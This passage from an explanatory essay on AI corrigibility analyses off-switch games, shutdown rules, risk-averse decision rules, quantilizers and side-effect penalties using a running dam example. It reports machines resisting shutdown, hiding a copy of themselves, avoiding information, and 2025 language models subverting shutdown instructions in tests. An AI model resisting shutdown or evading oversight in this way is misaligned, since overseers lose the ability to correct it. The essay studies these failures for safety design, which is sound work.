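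However, Russell's 0.1% measures how much value people lose when a capable machine maximises the substitute reward function. A substitute can agree with the true reward function on all but one outcome in a million and still cause a larger loss than that, as with the railway switches that crash two trains.

Yudkowsky thinks every prior anyone knows how to write down would fail badly. He expects that once more evidence was no longer worth collecting, the machine's average over the remaining possibilities would be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. He doesn't prove this, but *updated deference* supports it with the weaker claim that by 2017 no formal proposal for a prior that avoids this failure had survived criticism.

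Russell objects that replacing a list of human values with a method for learning them is real progress. He compares it to helping someone who can't guess the square root of a trillion-digit number by giving them an algorithm that provably calculates it. Yudkowsky agrees that a correct method for learning values is probably much simpler than the values themselves, but says nobody has one.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that behaviour alone can't reveal someone's preferences is better evidence for Yudkowsky's side than the record of failed proposals. It means Russell needs both a prior that includes the person's true preferences and a theory of how people choose that is accurate enough for the machine to identify those preferences from evidence. Choosing the prior carefully also isn't enough if Carey's sign error can get into the software.

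The Astral Codex Ten post concludes that the disagreement comes down to whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of people that nobody can correct. This seems right, and it means that preference uncertainty can't protect against its own failure. People will rarely need the off switch unless the method for learning preferences fails, and if it fails badly enough, the machine won't let them use the switch. Yudkowsky says that a machine built from an almost perfect design would not allow its designers to add a missing line of code.

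The objection is strongest for machines that can learn nearly everything relevant and can predict that they will. If a household robot can't easily find out whether its owner wants the old letters thrown away except by asking, it has a good reason to ask and to accept the answer. Machines like this may defer for a long time, but designers would have to expect their deference to weaken as they became more capable.

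### Machines that would rather not know

The dam agent and the paperclip machine both stop deferring because they have better ways to learn. Neth argues that a machine might also fail to defer because it avoids learning. The argument that more information can't hurt assumes a machine that maximises expected value and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Designers might have good reasons to build a different kind of machine.

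One alternative is a machine that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, as in the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility. In one version, the machine starts from the worst possible result and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the *square* of the chance of doing at least that well. An expected-value maximiser multiplies by the chance itself.

Suppose that such a machine has a plan with an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −10, and that an adviser judges plans correctly 75% of the time. If the machine goes ahead at once, its score is

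−10 + 0.8² × 20 = 2.8.

If it hears the adviser first, it will go ahead only if the adviser approves. It then has a 95% chance of getting at least 0 and a 60% chance of getting 10, so its score is

−10 + 0.95² × 10 + 0.6² × 10 ≈ 2.6.

The machine therefore prefers not to hear the advice, even though the advice is free. It can predict that if the adviser objected, it would rate the plan at about −3.5 and drop it. By its current standards, it would rather not risk dropping a good plan. An expected-value maximiser would be indifferent, because it would go ahead whatever the adviser said.

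A machine that avoids information doesn't always act recklessly. If the plan were equally likely to be good or bad, the risk-weighted machine would still refuse the advice, but it would do nothing. The example is still a problem for designers, who might choose this kind of machine because it seems more careful.

A machine that works with a range of probabilities, because it lacks the evidence for an exact one, can also prefer to avoid information. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* answers this kind of criticism by arguing that a machine can use exact probabilities to learn about imprecise preferences. This design is reasonable, but it restores the incentive to learn only for machines built this way.

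The requirement that the machine be certain it will update correctly is harder to meet. Exact updating is very hard to compute, and a sufficiently advanced machine would also realise that it is a physical object whose reasoning can go wrong. Neth has shown that if a machine gives any positive probability to updating incorrectly, there is some situation in which it should refuse free information.

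The size of this probability matters in practice. A chance that the dam agent will draw the opposite conclusion from a reliable answer has, if the agent takes it into account, the same effect as a chance of error by the residents, and at the original 0.5% the same 33% limit applies. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* argues that approximate updating is still better than ignoring uncertainty, but says that how machines should keep revising their beliefs over time is an open problem.

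Designers could avoid the problem with a switch that cuts the power, since the machine then doesn't have to interpret anything. But the machine also can't overrule a mistaken decision, so it has more reason to avoid the switch if people are fallible. Neth points out that designers can't fix this by making the machine believe that people never send misleading signals. It would then have a poor model of human psychology, and nobody would want to use it for important work that involves dealing with people.

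Neth's broader objection is that when people can send misleading signals, whether the machine defers depends on its prior, and the right prior is presumably just as hard to write down as the right reward function. The off-switch game was appealing because designers wouldn't have to write down that function, since the machine would defer to people whatever it currently believed. Neth uses Russell's example of a machine with a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine is confident enough that people would accept this, and doubts that it would understand their answer correctly, it goes ahead without asking.

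Neth argues against dismissing such failures as rare, as a supporter of the off-switch argument might. A single one could be irreversible, he says, and nobody has given a good reason to expect them to be rare, since people often mislead others and themselves about what they want. His examples show that a proof of deference is only as reassuring as its assumptions about the machine, and that weaker assumptions would cover more machines but prove much less. They don't show that failures will be common.

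### Making shutdown independent of the machine's beliefs

If designers want a switch that works even when the machine has learned the wrong thing, the machine needs a reason to respect the switch other than the information it provides. Thornley's theorems show why this is difficult. A machine that has a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed will try to cause or prevent the press, and a machine that discriminates well enough between outcomes to be useful will often have such a preference. For instance, a dam agent that can tell a gain of 10 from a gain of 9 will rarely value being on and being off exactly equally.

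The theorems rely on conditions that look harmless, so one response is to design a machine that violates one of them. Thornley himself proposes giving up completeness, the condition that an agent can compare any two outcomes. His machine would have preferences between outcomes in which it shuts down at the same time, but none between outcomes in which it shuts down at different times.

Having no preference in this sense is different from being indifferent. If a machine were indifferent between shutting down today and working until Friday, a bonus of 1 for working until Friday would make it prefer to keep working, which would give it a reason to protect itself. If it can't rank the two options, it still can't rank them when a small bonus is added to one. Someone torn between careers in music and medicine is in the same position if a slight rise in doctors' pay doesn't help them decide.

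Designers would have to specify what counts as shutting down and when it happens. They would also have to decide how the machine chooses between options it doesn't rank, which becomes complicated when the results of its actions are uncertain. One drawback is that a machine with no preference about when it shuts down has no reason to repair a broken switch.

### Putting shutdown above everything else

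*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* keeps a ranking of all outcomes and drops a different condition. It first considers a machine whose utility is the value of its task plus a bonus γ, which the machine gets if it is on when the person wants it on, or off when the person wants it off.

For the machine to obey, γ must be larger than anything it could gain by disobeying. The results at the dam range from −1,000 to +10, so any γ above 1,010 is enough. A machine in charge of a hundred such dams would need a γ above 101,000, and no finite number is enough for a machine that might take on any number of tasks. An infinite γ would leave an obedient machine unable to tell a good plan from a bad one, because infinity plus 10 is no larger than infinity minus 1,000.

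The solution is to score obedience and the task separately and compare them in order, as a dictionary compares the first letters of two words before the second. The machine first checks which option obeys the shutdown instruction, and considers the task only if the options are equally obedient. This ordering is called "non-Archimedean" because it lacks a property of ordinary numbers, that enough small amounts always add up to more than any large one. Here, no amount of water and power outweighs one act of obedience.

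The paper argues that designers should build in the top layer by hand, because a machine might not learn it properly from examples. Whether people want a machine to shut down depends on what they have just told it. If the training data leaves out that instruction, the machine learns whichever preference was more common. It will then try to cause its own shutdown if people mostly wanted it off, and try to prevent shutdown if they mostly wanted it on.

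Designers also have to specify whose instructions count, how the machine recognises them and what shutting down involves. *updated deference* mentions a machine that switches off its original hardware but leaves a hidden copy running elsewhere. The machine also needs a safe state to stop in. An aircraft's autopilot can shut down immediately because a qualified pilot is there to take over, but other systems would need a similar fallback.

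The problem with strict priority is most obvious when the machine is uncertain about the effects of its actions. If "do not kill" ranks above "fetch the coffee", a robot can never drive to the café, because driving always carries some risk of killing someone. The paper argues that shutdown avoids most of this trouble because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for the consequences. That is convincing for an instruction the machine has already received, but less convincing for future ones. If obeying those also takes absolute priority, the machine might spend all its time making sure it will hear them, since even a tiny increase in the chance of hearing them would outweigh its entire task.

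Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks several safety objectives instead of relying on a single shutdown rule. Such a ranking could cover more dangers, but each objective would need a definition and a fixed place in the order. Mistakes in the order can be harmful. If "keep the river in its course" ranked above "prevent floods", the dam agent would let a village flood to avoid moving the river by a metre.

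*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) describes an earlier design that adds a separate safety layer to a utility-maximising machine. The layer counteracts the machine's incentive to resist changes to its goals. It also gives the machine an incentive to protect the layer's key parts, which indifference alone doesn't do. Holtman proves that the layer works in a large set of "non-hostile universes". In a hostile universe, something may be strong enough to break the safety features. How the machine should behave after a successful attack is an unsolved problem.

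### What rules and uncertainty each provide

The main advantage of an explicit rule is that it doesn't weaken as the machine learns. A dam agent with a shutdown rule stops when the residents tell it to, whether it puts the chance that they value the valley at 0.5%, 0.05% or zero. It would also stop if its prior were badly wrong. Designers still have to get the rule right, but the definition of a shutdown instruction is much shorter and easier to test than a prior over everything people might want.

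The disadvantage is that the machine, like an indifferent one, obeys mistaken instructions as readily as good ones.

A rule about shutdown also doesn't give the machine a reason to tell people what it is about to do. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* therefore combines such a rule with uncertainty about people's preferences. Shutdown instructions take priority, and in a lower layer the uncertain machine asks people what they want when asking seems worthwhile. The results about deferring to fallible people still apply to the lower layer, assuming people make mistakes about tasks but not about whether they want the machine off. The paper leaves open how to build these layers into a real system. In tests, some language models from 2025 subverted shutdown instructions to finish a task.

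Even if designers managed to build the combined machine, the problem of the well-informed dam agent would remain. With only 0.05% doubt and a penalty of 1 for asking a question, the agent has no reason to ask the residents, and they haven't told it to stop. It diverts the river and destroys the valley before anyone objects.

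## Why averaging over possible preferences is not caution

Suppose the dam agent is back at its original 0.5% doubt and has nobody to ask and no way to find out more. Diverting the river scores 4.95 on average and keeping it as it is scores 0, so the agent, which maximises expected value, diverts it. It accepts a 0.5% chance of catastrophe in return for the water and power.

### An average of rewards is another reward

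Suppose a machine gives each candidate reward function R_θ a probability p(θ), and action a leads to outcome o with probability P(o|a). An expected-value maximiser scores the action by averaging over both the candidates and the outcomes:

Σ_θ p(θ) Σ_o P(o|a) R_θ(o) = Σ_o P(o|a) [ Σ_θ p(θ) R_θ(o) ].

The two sides add up the same terms in a different order. The part in square brackets is an outcome's average reward across the candidates. The right side is therefore the score that a machine would calculate if it were certain that this average was the true reward, so the uncertain machine ranks all actions in the same order as the certain one.

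The proof requires p(θ) to stay fixed. If an action could produce evidence about θ, the machine could plan to act differently depending on what it found, and a single fixed reward would generally not reproduce its behaviour. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) also point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that if their robot planned for the expected reward, it would ignore the uncertainty they had worked to calculate.

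Averaging still gives bad cases some weight. If p is the probability that the residents value the valley, the agent keeps the river when 1000p exceeds 10(1 − p), that is, when p is above about 0.99%. At a probability of 0.5%, it would also keep the river if losing the valley scored below −1,990. A machine that adopted the most likely candidate would divert the river unless p exceeded 50%.

### When averaging is good enough

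Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, defends averaging in some cases. He describes a robot between two squares, one of which gives a reward of 1 for each turn spent there. The robot assigns a 50.1% probability to the left square being the one with the reward. Its best plan is to go left and stay there forever, even with nearly even odds, because going back and forth wastes turns in the middle. Someone who wanted the robot on the right would also have told it to pick the more likely square and stay, if they didn't know in advance which square would seem more likely.

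Armstrong goes on to discuss how the dam differs from this example. One difference is that the true reward may start with too low a probability, because learning methods tend to favour simple candidates and human preferences are probably complicated. He considers this the hardest problem to rule out.

Rewards also often have diminishing returns. If 100 turns in a square were worth only ten times as much as one turn, and moving took no time, a robot with 100 turns would do best to spend about 50 in each square. Armstrong finds that even mildly diminishing returns make his robot keep visiting both squares. He suspects that people fear a robot that pursues only one reward because their own preferences have diminishing returns. For example, twice as much friendship would not make up for having no fun at all.

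Averaging also works better when one option suits several possible preferences. For example, diverting half of the river is worth 5 whatever the residents think of the valley, slightly more than the 4.95 for diverting all of it. But if the probability that they value the valley falls to 0.05%, diverting all of the river is worth about 9.5, and the agent does that instead.

Designers can therefore make an averaging machine more careful by giving it candidate preferences that rate losses severely enough. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, a proponent of risk-averse AI notes that diminishing returns of this kind are compatible with maximising expected utility. The machine's caution depends on how the candidates rate losses, so it fails if those ratings are wrong.

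### Worst cases and bad tails

The other approach changes the decision rule. The most cautious rule scores each action by its worst result under any candidate with a positive probability. Diverting the river then scores −1000 and keeping it scores 0, so the agent keeps the river even if there is only a one-in-a-trillion chance that the residents value the valley.

A less extreme rule, called conditional value at risk (CVaR), scores each action by the average of its worst cases. By the dam agent's estimate, half of the worst 1% of cases involve a loss of 1000 and half a gain of 10. The average is −495, so the agent keeps the river.

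This differs from using a single point in the distribution. Rostek (2010) analysed people who judge an action by a chosen quantile, such as the result that it beats 99% of the time. Choosing the lowest quantile gives the worst-case rule, and choosing the highest means judging an action only by its best case. A 1% quantile doesn't help at the dam, because it ignores any result worse than the cut-off and the catastrophe takes up only the worst 0.5% of cases.

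| Rule | Keep | Divert | Keeps the river if the chance of catastrophe exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 4.95 | 0.99% |
| 1% quantile | 0 | 10 | 1% |
| Average of the worst 1% | 0 | −495 | 0.0099% |
| Worst case | 0 | −1000 | 0 |

If the catastrophe has a probability below 1%, averaging the worst 1% of cases is like making the catastrophe 100 times more likely and then taking the ordinary average. The agent that has studied the residents for a year and has only 0.05% doubt left would still keep the river, because diverting it would score −40.5. If half-diversion is available, an agent following either cautious rule would choose it, since it is worth 5 in every case.

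*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) tests a tail average in a simulated pursuit game with two danger zones. Being in a zone gives a reward of 10 nine times out of ten and −90 otherwise, which averages zero, so an ordinary planner has no reason to stay out. Over 500 games for each set-up, a planner that based its choices on the worst 10% of cases reduced the tail loss by 97%. That planner was designed to reduce this kind of loss and was given the value of each result, so the test shows that the rule is usable, but not that it copes with unknown preferences. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025), a review, describes the general calculation as a game against an adversary and calls it intractable.

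A planner can also guard against bad luck while being reckless about preferences. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses a tail average with rewards learned from human comparisons, some of them corrupted. Its algorithm keeps a set of plausible reward functions and acts on the one under which the best plan scores highest. This optimism helps a learner explore, because each attempt leads to another question for people. At the dam, the algorithm would pick the reward function that counts only water and power, and divert the river.

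### Doubting the probabilities

The dam agent's figure of 0.5% may be wrong. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) presents a method that plans for the least favourable distribution of rewards within some distance of the one estimated from data. If the dam agent allowed for an error of half a percentage point, it would use a probability of 1%. Diverting the river would then average −0.1, so the agent would not divert it. The paper also bounds the error from estimating rewards with a limited number of samples. But the dam agent has no samples of how residents feel about losing a valley, so somebody has to choose how much error to allow for.

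Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give a formula that covers the range from the average to the worst case. They developed it for training language models, where the uncertainty often comes from an ensemble of reward models. Imagine an adversary who replaces the machine's probabilities with less favourable ones, but pays a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the originals. The machine should then score an action with uncertain reward r as

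−β ln E[e^(−r/β)].

The score is close to the average when β is very large, because the adversary can change little, and close to the worst case when β is very small. For diverting the river, the score is 1.3 when β is 1,000 and −6.1 when β is 500. The agent's decision changes when β is about 808, and the formula doesn't determine whether β should be above or below that.

If the belief about r follows a bell curve, the formula reduces to the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Hahami and colleagues recommend this shortcut when there are only a few reward models, because a small sample gives little information about the rest of the distribution. The shortcut works badly in the dam example, where nearly all the risk comes from one rare case. With β at 100, the full formula gives −471 and the shortcut gives −20. With β at 1, the shortcut gives about −2,533, worse than any possible outcome.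 Hahami and colleagues warn about this excessive pessimism and suggest tail averages when extreme errors are common.

They also show that a standard Bayesian derivation leads to the same formula with both signs reversed, so uncertainty *raises* an action's score. With β at 1,000, diverting the river would score 6.8, more than its plain average of 4.95. A machine that fully represents its uncertainty can therefore be less careful than one that ignores it.

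### Treating a stated reward as evidence

These rules need a distribution that includes the bad case. *Inverse Reward Design* proposes a way to get one from an ordinary proxy reward. The designer wrote the proxy with certain environments in mind, so the robot treats the proxy as evidence about what the designer wanted in those environments.

In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, and her training map has none. The robot treats the reward she programmed as a proxy for her true reward, and assumes she is more likely to choose a proxy if the behaviour it produces on that map scores well under the true one. It then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each candidate for the true reward. A candidate that prefers grass to dirt loses probability, because the behaviour Alice's proxy produces scores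 badly under it. Two candidates that differ only about lava keep their original odds relative to each other, because on a map without lava that behaviour scores the same under both.

The dam agent could reason similarly. If its designers tested the water-and-power objective only on rivers through empty desert, the agent can't infer from their omission of valleys whether people value them. The candidates can include things that the designers could not write down, since *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the true reward need not be among the proxies they could choose from.

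Calculating the posterior exactly is hard because the robot would have to work out how it would have behaved under every proxy Alice might have written. In one approximation, the robot finds the best behaviour on the training map according to her proxy, then treats that behaviour as if she had demonstrated it several times. The more reliable it assumes she is as a designer, the more demonstrations it counts.

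The posterior alone doesn't keep the robot off the lava. If lava is as likely to be good as bad, its average value is zero, and a robot that maximizes average value will walk across it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot sample candidate reward functions from the posterior and plan for the worst of them.

They tested this on grid maps in which 5% of the squares were lava, and measured how often robots entered it. In the simple versions, the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, and the new method reliably avoided the trouble caused by taking the proxy literally. One version had two sensors that agreed during training but disagreed about lava, which looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. The cautious robot went to the real target, where both sensors agreed.

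In the harder versions, each square produced 50 numbers and nothing identified lava. The robot still avoided lava when the designer's proxy was a simple function of those numbers. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier was likely to label some lava as target. The robot then had to reason about the designer using labels that no longer contained the information it needed.

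These are small maps with simple rewards, and the method needs candidates that come reasonably close to the true reward. It also assumes that designers make independent errors, but real designers may all forget the same thing.

The robot can apply the worst-case rule by picking the worst candidate for a whole path or separately at each step. Picking at each step can be too pessimistic. If one candidate rates terrain X at −10 and Y at +10, and another rates them the other way round, a path across both is worth 0 under either candidate, but the step-by-step rule scores it −20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nevertheless found the step-by-step rule much more robust. When the robot has only a sample of candidates, that rule works if any one of them rates lava badly, whereas the whole-path rule needs a single candidate that is pessimistic about every terrain at once.

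### Where zero lies and how long a unit is

The same paper identifies a problem that affects cautious rules but not averaging. A utility function has no natural zero, so adding a constant to all of a candidate's scores leaves the preferences unchanged. In the dam example, keeping the river scores 0 under both candidates. Here are the same preferences with diverting set to 0 instead:

| | Residents care only about water and power (99.5%) | Residents also value the valley (0.5%) |
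|---|---|---|
| Keep | −10 | +1000 |
| Divert | 0 | 0 |

Diverting the river still beats keeping it by 4.95 on average. But the worst case is now −10 for keeping it and 0 for diverting it, so diverting is also better when judged by the worst case or by the average of the worst 1% of cases.

Cautious rules therefore need a reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried the value of the starting position, the value of typical behaviour in training, and a measure of how much reward was available overall. Typical training behaviour worked best, probably because a robot on the test maps could usually find a path like the familiar ones. The researchers expect the right choice to depend on the situation. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also lists comparison with a baseline as one way to calculate a cautious policy. Leaving things as they were is a natural baseline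 for avoiding catastrophe, if that is safe.

Scoring actions by regret, the shortfall from the best available action under each candidate, removes the need to choose a zero. Keeping the river has a regret of at most 10 and diverting it has a regret of up to 1000, wherever zero is set. *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) combines regret with tail averages. It studies the smallest tail regret that a learner can guarantee under the least favourable prior, which addresses the worry that the prior is wrong. However, its learner repeats a task over many episodes, whereas the decision about the valley can't be repeated.

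People's choices don't determine the size of the units, and neither does using regret. Multiplying the second column of the dam table by ten would make even the averaging agent keep the river. Armstrong worries that a machine will put most of its effort into candidates whose high scores are easy to reach, whether or not those candidates are true. He recommends rescaling the candidates to make them comparable, though he says every standard method introduces some distortion.

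Scaling each candidate so that its best available result counts as 1 and its worst as 0 can cause a large distortion, because losing the valley then matters exactly as much as missing the water and power. The averaging agent would divert the river whenever the chance that the residents valued the valley was below 50%. It seems better to set the unit by something that the candidates value equally. If water and power are worth the same to people whatever they think of the valley, a score of −1000 means a loss a hundred times as large as the gain from diverting. This doesn't work for candidates that have nothing in common.

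### Far-fetched hypotheses and paralysis

If leaving things alone always scores zero, the worst-case rule permits an action only when it scores at least zero under every candidate. With the broad prior that Russell recommends, even mowing a meadow or moving a chair will score below zero under some candidate, so the machine will never do anything.

Minimizing worst-case regret instead can produce the opposite error. Suppose the dam agent assigns a one-in-a-million probability to the hypothesis that residents desperately want the river moved, and keeping the river would have a regret of 5,000 if that were true. Keeping the river now has a larger worst-case regret than diverting it, so the agent diverts it because of a hypothesis it considers almost certainly false.

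Tail averages are less sensitive. The new hypothesis raises the tail regret of keeping the river from 10 to about 10.5, compared with about 500 for diverting it. But if the regret under that hypothesis were 100 million, the tail regret of keeping the river would be about 10,000, and the machine would divert it. A number that large would also dominate an ordinary average. These rules need a limit on how much can be at stake under any hypothesis, or a probability below which the machine ignores a hypothesis, but either limit could exclude a real catastrophe.

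Some designs make paralysis less serious by giving a pessimistic agent a mentor, who takes over when every action looks too risky.

### Choosing from what trusted people would do

Jessica Taylor, while a researcher at MIRI, proposed a machine that is cautious without a list of possible preferences. She called it a quantilizer, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the design. The machine starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as how likely a human expert would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by the proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution.

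Let γ(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution. Restricting the choice to the top fraction q multiplies the probability of each action by at most 1/q. If h(a) is the harm an action does, and harm is never negative, then

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ Σ_a (γ(a)/q) h(a) = (1/q) × expected harm under γ.

When q is 0.1, the machine does at most ten times as much harm on average as it would by drawing actions from the trusted distribution. This limit doesn't depend on the proxy, so it holds however wrong the proxy is.

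Suppose expert dam operators would divert a river like this one once in 10,000 cases, and the proxy omits the valley. A maximiser certainly diverts the river. A quantilizer diverts it with probability 0.1% if q is 0.1, or 1% if q is 0.01. This protection works even if nobody thought of the valley, which is an advantage over every rule that works from a prior.

Taylor also shows that a quantilizer is the best machine with this guarantee. If a different machine raised some action's probability by a factor of more than 1/q, that action might be the only harmful one, and the bound would fail. Within this limit, a machine does best by raising the probabilities of the top-ranked actions as far as it can, as a quantilizer does.

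The bound is much weaker over repeated decisions. Suppose a dam bursts if its operators open a sluice too far three days in a row, and experts do so on 1% of days. The experts' chance of bursting it over three days is one in a million. If the proxy gives opening the sluice too far a high score, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 does it on 10% of days, and its chance of bursting the dam is one in a thousand. Choosing a whole three-day plan at once would restore the tenfold limit, but the machine would need a trusted distribution over complete plans.

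*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would set q. Lowering q seems to improve performance but raises the risk, possibly until the machine suddenly fails. According to the paper, there is also no special reason for a quantilizer to preserve its own method when it improves itself or builds other agents. Taylor partly answers this by arguing that a quantilizer will rarely hand its work to a maximiser if doing so has a low probability under the trusted distribution. A more basic difficulty, mentioned in the Forethought discussion, is that nobody has settled how to train a quantilizer.

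### Optimising a little

Marklund and colleagues prove a related result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Their agent starts by choosing at random among the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or what people want. It then makes policies with higher proxy scores more likely by multiplying each policy's probability by e^(λ × proxy score) and rescaling, where λ is the optimisation pressure. When λ is zero, the agent performs at the contemporary value, which is roughly the value of things as they are.

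The theorem applies if there is some chance that these starting policies differ in true value. In that case, however little information designers can convey about the true reward, the agent performs better than the contemporary value for some proxy and some positive λ. Marklund and colleagues prove this using a proxy equal to the true reward times a small number k, plus independent noise. As λ starts to rise from zero, performance improves at a rate of k times the average variance in true value among the starting policies. That rate is positive, so a small enough positive λ improves performance.

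Suppose there are two starting policies, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and nobody knows which is which. Choosing between them at random is worth 0.5 on average. With k at 0.1, the variance is 0.25 and performance rises at a rate of 0.025 per unit of λ, so a λ of 0.1 raises performance to about 0.5025. The theorem guarantees an improvement, but the improvement can be this small.

It also doesn't give designers a way to find a safe λ. Independent noise is an unusually harmless kind of error. Stopping at the right point is difficult too. The designers of the content recommender, for instance, would have had to measure the attributes their proxy left out to see when it passed its peak.

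If proxy scores lie between 0 and 1, no policy becomes more than e^λ times as likely as it was under the starting distribution. When λ is about 2.3, this gives the same tenfold limit on harm as a quantilizer with q = 0.1. Both methods need a very safe starting distribution, and designers must choose the limit without knowing how wrong the proxy is.

### What caution gives up

A limit on how likely a machine is to do something terrible also limits how likely it is to do something brilliant. If an expert has a one in a million chance of finding a cure, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 has at most a one in ten thousand chance. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a system that samples once from what a good human would do, and is therefore very unlikely to take over the world and equally unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their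 cautious robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava. They expect asking the designer further questions to be important.

Out of a thousand dams like the one in the example, people would value the valley at about five. Diverting every river would gain 9,950 and lose 5,000. If the table is accurate, an agent that diverted none would give up a net 4,950, which is a lot to lose for safety.

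But how much caution gives up depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. If ten of the valleys mattered instead of five, diverting every river would lose slightly more than it gained. The estimate could just as easily be too high, and then caution gives up even more. However, an agent that keeps a river can still divert it later, and the scores in the table don't include the value of that option.

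## Keeping options open when values are unknown

Suppose the dam agent can wait for a survey that will show, by the end of the first year, whether the residents value the valley. Of the 10 points for water and power, 1 would come in that first year and 9 afterwards. Losing the valley still scores −1000, whenever it happens. If the agent considers only its current beliefs, diverting the river now is worth 4.95, diverting it next year is worth about 3.96 and never diverting it is worth 0, so it diverts the river now. If it plans to use the survey, it will wait and divert the river only if the residents don't value the valley. Waiting is then worth 99.5% of 9, or about 8.96, so the agent leaves the river alone for now.

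### Option value

The economists Arrow and Fisher introduced this kind of reasoning in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out a simple version with two periods. Someone must decide whether to develop a piece of land, and can't undo the development. Let B₁(d) and B₂(d, θ) be the benefits in each period, where d is 1 if the land is developed and 0 if it isn't. Nobody learns θ until the second period begins. For someone who will choose again after learning θ, leaving the land alone at first is worth

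B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}].

For someone who settles the second choice in advance, it is worth

B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

The option value is the first amount minus the second. It is never negative, by Good's theorem about free information. Fisher says that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, ignored this difference.

In the dam example, the option value is 8.955 − 3.955 = 5. The agent gains the same amount by asking a reliable resident, because the survey and the resident prevent the same possible loss. The result doesn't depend on risk aversion, so even a machine that maximises expected value has a reason to avoid irreversible change.

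Waiting also gives up the first year's water and power, so its net advantage over diverting now is about 4. In *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, Traeger (2014) distinguishes this net advantage from the value of learning, because economists use "option value" for both. In *Information and the concept of option value*, Hanemann (1989) notes that some conclusions change when people can develop land partially, as the dam agent could by diverting half the river.

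The OECD lists three conditions for this kind of option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. If the survey had less than about a 20% chance of settling the question, the agent would do better to divert the river now. If the agent starts out certain that the residents don't value the valley, the option value is zero.

### Measuring lost options

Several researchers have therefore tried to make machines preserve options without a list of what people might value. Their usual example is a robot that must carry a box quickly across a room with a vase in the way. The reward function doesn't mention vases. Breaking the vase would be a side effect, a change that the task doesn't require. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy is to leave unmentioned attributes alone, which requires a way to detect such changes.

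One approach is to penalise the robot for anything it can't undo. But making an omelette requires breaking eggs, and *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) points out that this penalty is the same for breaking an egg as for setting the kitchen on fire. Once the task requires one irreversible action, the penalty gives the robot no further reason to be careful.

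Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how many options an action removes. Let R(s, x) be how easily the robot can get from state s to state x. It is 1 if the robot is already there, falls with each step needed, and is 0 if x is out of reach. If s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state for comparison and N is the number of possible states, the penalty is

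(1/N) Σₓ max{R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0}.

If there are 1,000 states and we ignore how long they take to reach, the penalty is 0.01 for breaking an egg, which puts 10 states out of reach, and 0.9 for starting a fire, which puts 900 out of reach. Designers multiply the penalty by a constant and subtract the result from the task reward, so a reward can be large enough to justify breaking the egg but too small to justify starting the fire.

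The 2020 paper derives a similar measure from the idea that people may want the robot to do something else later. When a task ends in state s, the robot receives an extra reward of

β Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ(s),

where F(i) is the probability of future task i, Vᵢ(s) is the best result the robot could expect on that task, and β sets the importance of future tasks. This resembles the value of waiting in Fisher's model, because it averages the best achievable result over the things people might want. The paper makes every possible goal state equally likely, so nobody has to think of vases in advance.

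Krakovna and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds. When the task itself required something irreversible, a robot that tried only to keep its starting state reachable caused as many side effects as a robot with no penalty. The future-task robot caused none when it used exact calculations, but the exact method ran out of memory on the largest test. On that test, a neural network approximation averaged about one side effect per attempt, compared with three for a robot with no penalty.

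### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the machine a set of auxiliary reward functions and penalise changes in how well it could pursue them. Designers expect to correct the main reward function after seeing mistakes, so the machine should stay able to pursue the corrected version. If Qᵢ(s, a) is the most auxiliary reward i that the machine could collect after action a, and ∅ means doing nothing, the machine maximises

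R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

For example, suppose the machine could collect 10 from each of three auxiliary rewards, and breaking a vase would reduce one of those amounts to 4. The machine would lose 6 out of a total of 30, so the fraction is 0.2. The designers choose λ, which sets how much this fraction matters.

The formula penalises gains as well as losses. A machine that avoids shutdown can collect more of almost any reward, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it from disabling its off switch. Turner and colleagues tested this and other behaviour in five grid worlds:

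| Behaviour to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
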